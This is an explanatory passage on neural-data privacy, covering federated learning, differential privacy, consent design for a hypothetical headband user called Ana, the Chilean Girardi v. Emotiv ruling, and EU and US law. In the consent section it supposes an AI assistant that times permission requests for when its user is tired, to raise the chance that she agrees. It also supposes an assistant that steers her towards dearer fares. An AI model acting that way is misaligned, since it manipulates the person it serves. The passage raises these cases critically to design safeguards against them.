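Federated learning lets a company train a shared model without collecting users' neural recordings. The company sends the current model to each user's phone, which trains it briefly on local data and returns only the changes to the weights. A server averages the changes and sends out an improved model. Training uses the phone's battery and storage, and the company has trouble finding faulty recordings because it cannot see them. One phone's changes can still reveal something about its owner, so a careful system hides individual changes and gives the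 server only their sum. Federated learning does not restrict the model's purpose, so a company could use it to predict when people are most likely to give in to a sales offer.

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result, by adding random noise. Its standard definition is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here M is the procedure that produces the result, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Changing Ana's data can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 when ε = 1.

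The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference one person could make. If 1,000 users have focus scores from 0 to 100 and the maker publishes the average, changing one person's score moves it by at most 0.1. Laplace noise, a common choice, then has an average size of about 0.1 points at ε = 1, so the published average is still useful. If the maker applies the same guarantee to Ana's own score, one person can change the result by 100 points, so the noise is also typically 100 points and the score becomes worthless. Differential privacy is therefore suitable for training a decoder on data from thousands of people, but not for telling Ana's assistant how she feels.

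Experiments with EEG show a similar trade-off. In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, Sadiq (2026) added noise to features from individual patients' recordings and found that the features' usefulness depended strongly on the kind of noise and its settings. Keeping them useful was difficult in small clinical datasets where some groups had few patients.

A more selective approach is to rewrite the signal for one purpose. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce altered EEG from which software could still identify sleep stages. This substantially reduced the chance of re-identifying the sleepers, though it lacked the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. The altered recording may be useless for anything else, so Ana could not expect a doctor to find a seizure in it later. But that loss also helps protect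 her, because it limits what else a maker that promised only to track her sleep could learn from the recording.

### Is neural data special?

Limiting only neural data may be misdirected effort if other data reveal the same facts. In Politico in May 2026, the bioethicist Anna Wexler objected to singling out neural data for this reason. Ana's case strongly supports Wexler's objection. The assistant reads Ana's mail and sees her purchases, so if she orders sleeping pills and answers messages at three in the morning, it could guess that she has insomnia without any neural data. A law that covered only neural data would also let a company stop using the headband and infer her stress from her watch.

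Rafael Yuste, the neuroscientist behind the Neurorights Foundation, thinks that brain data need protection before the technology matures. He points to an experiment in which his laboratory read the brain activity of mice watching moving stripes, then used lasers to activate the same neurons with the screen off. The mice licked for water just as if they had seen the stripes. In an article on Huxiu, Yuste says that what researchers can do in mice today, they can do in humans tomorrow. The experiment is a good reason to prepare rules for powerful implants, but it is weak evidence about headbands because it relied on lasers aimed at identified neurons. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, he makes a more modest legal proposal, which is to define neural data as a specific type of personal data and apply the existing rules for sensitive data to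 it, as some American states have begun to do.

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University and a co-author of Hanley's, supports special protection for reasons that do not depend on how much EEG reveals. With Hanley and colleagues, she argues that people have stronger claims over neural data because the data come from their bodies, and because doctors and researchers have historically collected them under strict rules. A patient who agreed to an epilepsy study did not expect to help train a general-purpose model. Wexler's objection does not refute this argument, since a company can break the terms on which someone shared data even if it learns nothing new. The argument is weaker for consumer headbands, whose recordings never had clinical protection, and it applies equally to blood samples and heart recordings.

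Ana can judge roughly what most of her other data reveals, for example by reading an e-mail before she sends it. She cannot inspect her EEG this way, and neither she nor the maker knows what later models will extract from it. Voice recordings and DNA share this problem, which supports strict limits on keeping any raw signal from the body, not just brain signals.

An experiment could test whether EEG adds anything to what a company already knows. A researcher could try to predict users' stress or spending from their mail, purchases and smartwatch data, then add the headband's EEG data and measure how much the predictions improve. If they didn't improve, Wexler would be right about that product, and its maker would lose its main reason for collecting EEG. If they improved a lot, Yuste would have better evidence than his mouse experiments. Either way, a rule against selling the conclusion that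 Ana is depressed should apply whether the company drew it from her brain data, her watch or her shopping.

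## Obtaining consent and meeting the law

Ana might gladly let a company use her recordings to train a seizure detector, but object if it used them to set her train fares. She can make that distinction only if the company asks her about each use. Companies usually ask once, by requiring her to accept their terms before the headband will work.

### Why one agreement is not enough

Ana's brain responses are involuntary, so the consent she gives in advance covers thousands of reactions that she can't predict or suppress. The assistant can also provoke some of these reactions on purpose, as in cognitive probing.

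A user cannot foresee what later models will find in her neural recordings. If a headband's maker told her in 2026 that it measured focus, she did not agree to let a 2031 model search the same recordings for signs of dementia. Hanley and colleagues count consent among the main ethical concerns about brain foundation models.

An assistant that reads neural signals may be able to detect when its user is likely to give permission. Suppose it asks her once a week to let it send her recordings to a partner company, and she has a 10% chance of agreeing when she is rested and a 30% chance when she is tired. If her answers are independent, ten requests while she is rested will produce at least one yes with a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Ten requests while she is tired raise that to 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. Even 65% is too high for something she would refuse nine times out of ten, so a consent procedure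 has to limit how often the assistant asks as well as when.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ruled that accepting a headset's terms did not mean agreeing to everything in them. The plaintiff was Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator who had campaigned for a 2021 amendment that added protection for brain activity to Chile's constitution.

Girardi bought an Emotiv EEG headset and chose the free licence. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) explains that Emotiv gave users their own recordings only if they bought a "Pro" licence. Otherwise the data stayed in the company's cloud, even after a user deleted the account. The privacy policy also let Emotiv keep the data and share it with third parties for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved.

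Emotiv replied that he had accepted the terms. The court held that buying and using a device is not consent to scientific research, which requires a specific agreement that states the purpose. It found that Emotiv had violated his constitutional rights and ordered the company to delete his data. It also told Chile's health and customs authorities to check whether the headset and its handling of data complied with the law.

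José Muñoz, who wrote the article in The Transmitter, says no court had made such a ruling before. He is not neutral, since he contributed to a brief supporting Girardi. The judgment binds only the parties and relies partly on a constitutional clause that few countries have. A builder elsewhere can still adopt its main principle, that accepting a product's terms does not mean agreeing to every later use of the data.

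### What people understand and want

Few people read the terms they agree to. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause demanding their first-born child as payment.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, commissioned a citizens' jury on neurotechnology in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* (2026), the 20 jurors thought standard terms were too complex and full of jargon for people to give informed consent. Their top priorities were freedom of choice and control. They wanted companies to require opt-in consent and explain both the main and secondary uses of the data. They were also surprised that UK law does not automatically give brain data its strictest protection.

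Twenty jurors cannot represent a country, and they had time to deliberate, which a customer setting up a headband does not have. Device owners might also be more relaxed about the data than these members of the public, or experience might have made them warier. The Muse customer had worn his headband for years and still did not know whether his recordings had trained an AI system, so long use does not guarantee understanding.

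A maker can test whether its customers understand what they agreed to. After they consent, it could ask them whether the agreement lets it search last year's recordings for signs of depression. If 40 out of 100 customers answer incorrectly, at most 60 gave informed consent.

### A consent procedure for Ana

Every permission is off by default. Ana can grant each one separately, except that inference and learning require sensing. Her headband cannot stimulate, so the last row would apply only if she got a device that could.

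| Permission | What she agrees to | How long it lasts | If she refuses or withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Recording at times she chooses, with raw signals deleted on a fixed schedule | 12 months | She types or speaks her instructions |
| Each inference | One conclusion for one use, such as "tired" to hold back routine mail | 6 months | The decoder stops producing it, and the software deletes stored results |
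| Learning | Adjusting her own assistant to reactions she has confirmed | 6 months | She gets a version that never learned from her signals |
| Sharing | One recipient, one purpose and one set of data | Until the stated purpose ends | Her service and its price stay the same |
| Stimulation | A target, a maximum dose and a timing rule | 3 months | The device goes to a setting her doctors know to be safe |

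The procedure then works as follows.

1. Separate software, with no access to the decoder, asks the questions on the first Sunday of each month. Every user gets the same wording.
2. Ana answers by tapping or typing. A brain signal never counts as an answer.
3. She answers one short question about what she has just allowed. If she gets it wrong, the software explains and leaves the permission off.
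4. Permission for sharing or stimulation takes effect only after she confirms it the next day. She confirms stimulation with the device off, or at the safe lower dose if stopping would be dangerous.
5. If she refuses, the software does not ask again for a year unless she brings it up.
6. If she ignores a renewal request, the permission lapses.

Keeping these permissions up to date shouldn't take much of the user's time. Ten permissions that each last six months need 20 renewals a year, or fewer than two a month. Each permission names a conclusion and a use, so an update that detects tiredness more accurately doesn't need a new one. An update that starts to detect anxiety does need one, as does running any new decoder on old recordings.

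Withdrawing consent should take one tap, but it cannot undo everything. A recipient may already have copied the data, and a company cannot cleanly remove Ana's contribution from a model trained on thousands of people's data. Training a shared model therefore belongs under sharing, even if the recordings never leave the maker's servers. The request for permission has to include a clear statement of these limits.

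Users are free to refuse the headband only if the service remains usable without it. The maker can test this by giving the same errands to versions with and without the headband. The version without it will miss some of Ana's silent reactions, but it should not answer mail more slowly or hide features that don't need a brain signal.

Some critics think consent is the wrong foundation for privacy protection. *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (Null, 2026), a critique of a proposed American privacy law, calls it a fiction that people can read endless privacy policies and protect their interests alone. Null prefers baseline protections that apply whatever the user clicks. Asking for consent in short, separate questions answers part of this criticism, but the rest is right. The maker should never ask Ana to let it sell estimates of the most she would pay, because her specification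 forbids that use and a yes she gives when tired should not override it.

### When the device is the user's only voice

A person who speaks only through an implant cannot refuse sensing without losing the ability to speak, whereas someone wearing a headband can take it off and use a phone. If the maker ties other permissions to sensing, the implant user has no real choice about those either. The maker should therefore keep the communication service running whatever the user decides about inference, training or sharing, and ask for nothing in exchange.

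The user's answer may also have to pass through the maker's own decoder. If the decoder misreads one yes-or-no answer in ten, a person who means no has a 10% chance of appearing to agree. Requiring three yeses reduces that chance to 0.1% if the errors are independent, but a decoder biased towards yes will make the same mistake each time. Reversing one of the questions would reveal the bias. If the person appears to say yes to both "May the company keep these recordings?" and "Should the company delete these recordings?", the software should not record consent.

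Requiring three correct readings would also reject 27% of genuine agreements (1 − 0.9³). That rejection rate is acceptable when the company wants training data but would be cruel when the user wants pain relief, so requests for care need a lower standard of proof.

Confirming consent through a second channel is better than repeating the question through the same decoder. T15, the long-term home user, approved his decoded sentences with an eye tracker, which did not share the speech decoder's errors. People with a progressive disease such as ALS can also record their wishes while they still have another way to communicate, and name a representative for later. The representative should not work for the device's maker. Carers also have a conflict of interest if the device makes their job easier, although they may understand the user best.

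A person who has difficulty communicating may still be able to decide, so staff should ask them first, however long the answer takes. If someone has no reliable way to communicate, a representative should authorise only what communication and care require. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, include sections on consent for vulnerable people and on renewed consent for secondary use.

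### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one basis, and it must be specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. But a company can sometimes rely on another basis, such as needing the data to fulfil a contract or having a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. The law may therefore allow uses that Ana never agreed to.

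Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. A consumer company will usually need explicit consent to process these. A recording that reveals Ana's insomnia would probably count as health data, but a focus score might not. At an April 2026 event reported by the European Brain Council, one speaker called the legal status of brain data ambiguous and described a grey zone between wellness and medicine.

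According to heise online's *No to black mirror fantasies*, the Berlin Group, an international working group of data-protection authorities, advises companies to treat both neural data and conclusions drawn from them as potentially sensitive. The group also says that people should use neurotechnology only voluntarily, with explicit consent that they can revoke at any time. The advice is not legally binding, but a builder who follows it does not have to guess how a court would classify each signal.

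### The EU AI Act

Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the Act generally applies to AI systems that support neurotechnology, though it does not regulate neurotechnology directly. The Act would cover both Ana's decoder and her language model.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies even if the company did not intend the distortion. A related ban covers exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

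Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions that machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier because they give more control over what a person perceives. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no separate offence. The recital also mentions harms that accumulate over time. Steering Ana once to a fare that costs $50 too much is unlikely to count as significant harm, but doing so every week for years might.

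The Act also restricts emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. It bans the practice at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the organisation that uses such a system must tell the people exposed to it. It is less clear how that duty applies when a customer puts on the headband herself. An amendment in July 2026 postponed further duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, until December 2027.

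Recital 18 of the EU AI Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of emotion. The most useful label for a seller to have for Ana may be "tired", which the rules on emotion recognition would not cover, although the ban on manipulation still could.

Elizalde Carranza concludes that the Act may reduce many of the risks and that new "neurorights" may be unnecessary. That seems right for severe manipulation but too optimistic for small, repeated steering. Colarocco, in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, objects that the ban covers AI systems but leaves out equally manipulative designs that use ordinary statistics. This gap matters less for Ana, whose assistant uses AI. Colarocco also argues that the GDPR's strongest protections miss psychological profiles inferred from online behaviour. Ana's assistant could build such a profile from her mail.

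### State laws in the United States

Colorado became the first American state to protect neural data when its amended privacy law took effect in August 2024. The law requires consent for sensitive data, but Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* notes that it covers biological data, including neural data, only if a company uses or intends to use the data for identification. A company that used Ana's EEG only to read her mood could argue that the law did not apply.

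California's privacy law has covered neural data since January 2025. Large companies covered by the law do not need Ana's consent before collecting the data, but she can limit some uses and opt out of sales. In 2026 the legislature passed a ban on selling sensitive personal information, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as "a step too far", according to Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026). He signed a separate law that, from January 2027, extends the right to deletion to data that a company obtained from someone other than the consumer. This could help Ana if the maker had passed her recordings to another company.

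The vetoed ban on selling brain data would still have let companies use the data themselves. In a CalMatters article republished by Jefferson Public Radio, Nita Farahany said that a ban on sales would make no difference for large companies such as Meta if they kept brain data for their own purposes, such as personalised advertising.

Other states have gone further on consent. Montana has required consent for neurotechnology data since October 2025, with separate consent for disclosure to third parties. Connecticut's amended law, which took effect in July 2026, classifies neural data as sensitive, which generally means that companies need consent. It also requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Vermont has passed a law with similar provisions, but it is not yet in force. Mondaq's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* gives its start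 date as 1 January 2028, while The National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) lists 2027. The Vermont law explicitly counts inferences as personal data, so it could cover the label "tired" as well as the neural recording it was inferred from.

Consent offers little protection at work, because employees may not feel able to refuse. From 1 January 2027, California will instead ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). If Ana's employer paid for her headband and received its data, this law could apply. But it has an exception for safety and a maximum penalty of $500 per violation. The researcher Alexander Kies told CalMatters that he expects employers to begin by monitoring fatigue and later use the data for management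 decisions. A broad reading of the safety exception would permit fatigue monitoring, so the authorities would have to watch for employers using the data to manage staff.

### Federal law and proposals

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In November 2026, Antonopoulos explained in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data, and that its rule on breaches of health data probably applies too. If the maker promised Ana never to sell her recordings and then sold them, the FTC could pursue it for deception. But the FTC judges these practices case by case, and it cannot regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

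The proposed MIND Act, announced by three Democratic senators in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how companies use neural data and related signals, such as heart rate and eye movements, and to recommend a framework for protecting them. It would not by itself give Ana any new permissions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Experts interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) did not expect a federal data-privacy law that year.

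Another bill, the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, could weaken existing protections by replacing state privacy laws with a single national standard. It would give people rights to access and delete their data but would not let them sue companies, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Null objects that companies could collect any data they needed for purposes stated in their own privacy policies.

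### Definitions that cover too little or too much

State laws differ on which nerves their definitions of neural data cover. Connecticut protects only measurements of the central nervous system, which would include Ana's EEG but not readings from a wristband that detects signals on their way to her hand. California also includes the peripheral nerves, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. If the assistant infers from her e-mails that she is depressed, California's neural-data provision therefore does not apply, although other privacy rules may.

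A wider definition of neural data could cover too many products. EuroDIG's *Neurotechnology and privacy* (2025), a report from a European forum on internet governance, warns that "everything could potentially be called 'neural data'". Nerves control where a person looks and how fast their heart beats, so a broad law might cover a games console that tracks the player's gaze. If every such product required special consent, people would soon stop reading the requests.

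Muñoz proposes to regulate neural data by how people use them rather than where they come from. He argues that, without halting basic science, this would protect the people whose data researchers use. It would also answer Anna Wexler's objection to singling out neural data. But a rule about uses can come too late for recordings a company has already stored, so the law would still need strict limits on keeping raw signals.

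### Recommendations without legal force

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology by acclamation. *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, by Curtis, who represents UNESCO in New Delhi, calls it the first global standard in the field. The Recommendation's principles include mental privacy, transparency and meaningful human oversight. It also extends ethical oversight beyond medicine, so it is relevant to consumer headbands. Governments can use it to write laws, but Ana cannot enforce it against a company.

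The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, issued a statement on neuro-AI in September 2026 through the Ethics Advice Mechanism. The group argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow a goal. It focuses on "infrastructures", the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices that together collect neural data and reuse them in new products. Those who build these systems make political and economic choices that no individual user can settle by giving or refusing consent.

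Ana's refusal to contribute to a brain foundation model does not stop an employer from using that model on her. If hospitals, schools and headband makers all come to rely on the same model, her right to delete her own files gives her no say in what the model's owner does next.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's recommendations, which include public-interest oversight of these infrastructures and a review of how well existing EU law covers them. The group also recommends stronger protection for neural data and the inferences drawn from them, so it wants to add to individual rights, not replace them. Its argument is persuasive for shared models but less useful for a private assistant that learns only from Ana on her own phone, where her permissions are still her main protection.

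### Ana's permissions under current law

| Permission | EU law | US law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A legal basis, with explicit consent if the data are in a special category | Consent in Connecticut and Montana; in Colorado, only for data used for identification; in California, a right to limit some uses | Most states have no specific rule on neural data |
| Each inference | A legal basis for each purpose; limits on emotion recognition | Varies by state; Vermont's new law covers inferences | The EU's emotion rules leave out fatigue |
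| Learning | A legal basis, and no harmful manipulation | Connecticut requires disclosure of language-model training | No specific ban on using her reactions as a reward |
| Sharing | A legal basis, with explicit consent for special categories | Consent in Connecticut and Montana; a right to opt out of sales in California | California does not usually treat a transfer in a merger as a sale |
| Stimulation | Device rules, even for some non-medical products | Federal rules for medical devices | The EU's list of non-medical brain stimulators does not mention ultrasound |

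A builder who used Ana's full procedure everywhere would ask for more permission than most of these laws require. The safety rules for stimulators would still apply, and banned uses would still be illegal.

The law is least settled on when a company may ask for consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and California, Colorado and Connecticut do not accept consent obtained through a "dark pattern", meaning an interface designed to undermine a person's choice. A request that appears only when the headband's readings suggest that Ana is tired might count as a dark pattern, but this is untested. A fiduciary duty would forbid such a request more clearly, if a court recognised one. Until then, the maker can avoid the question by keeping the decoder's output from the software that requests consent.
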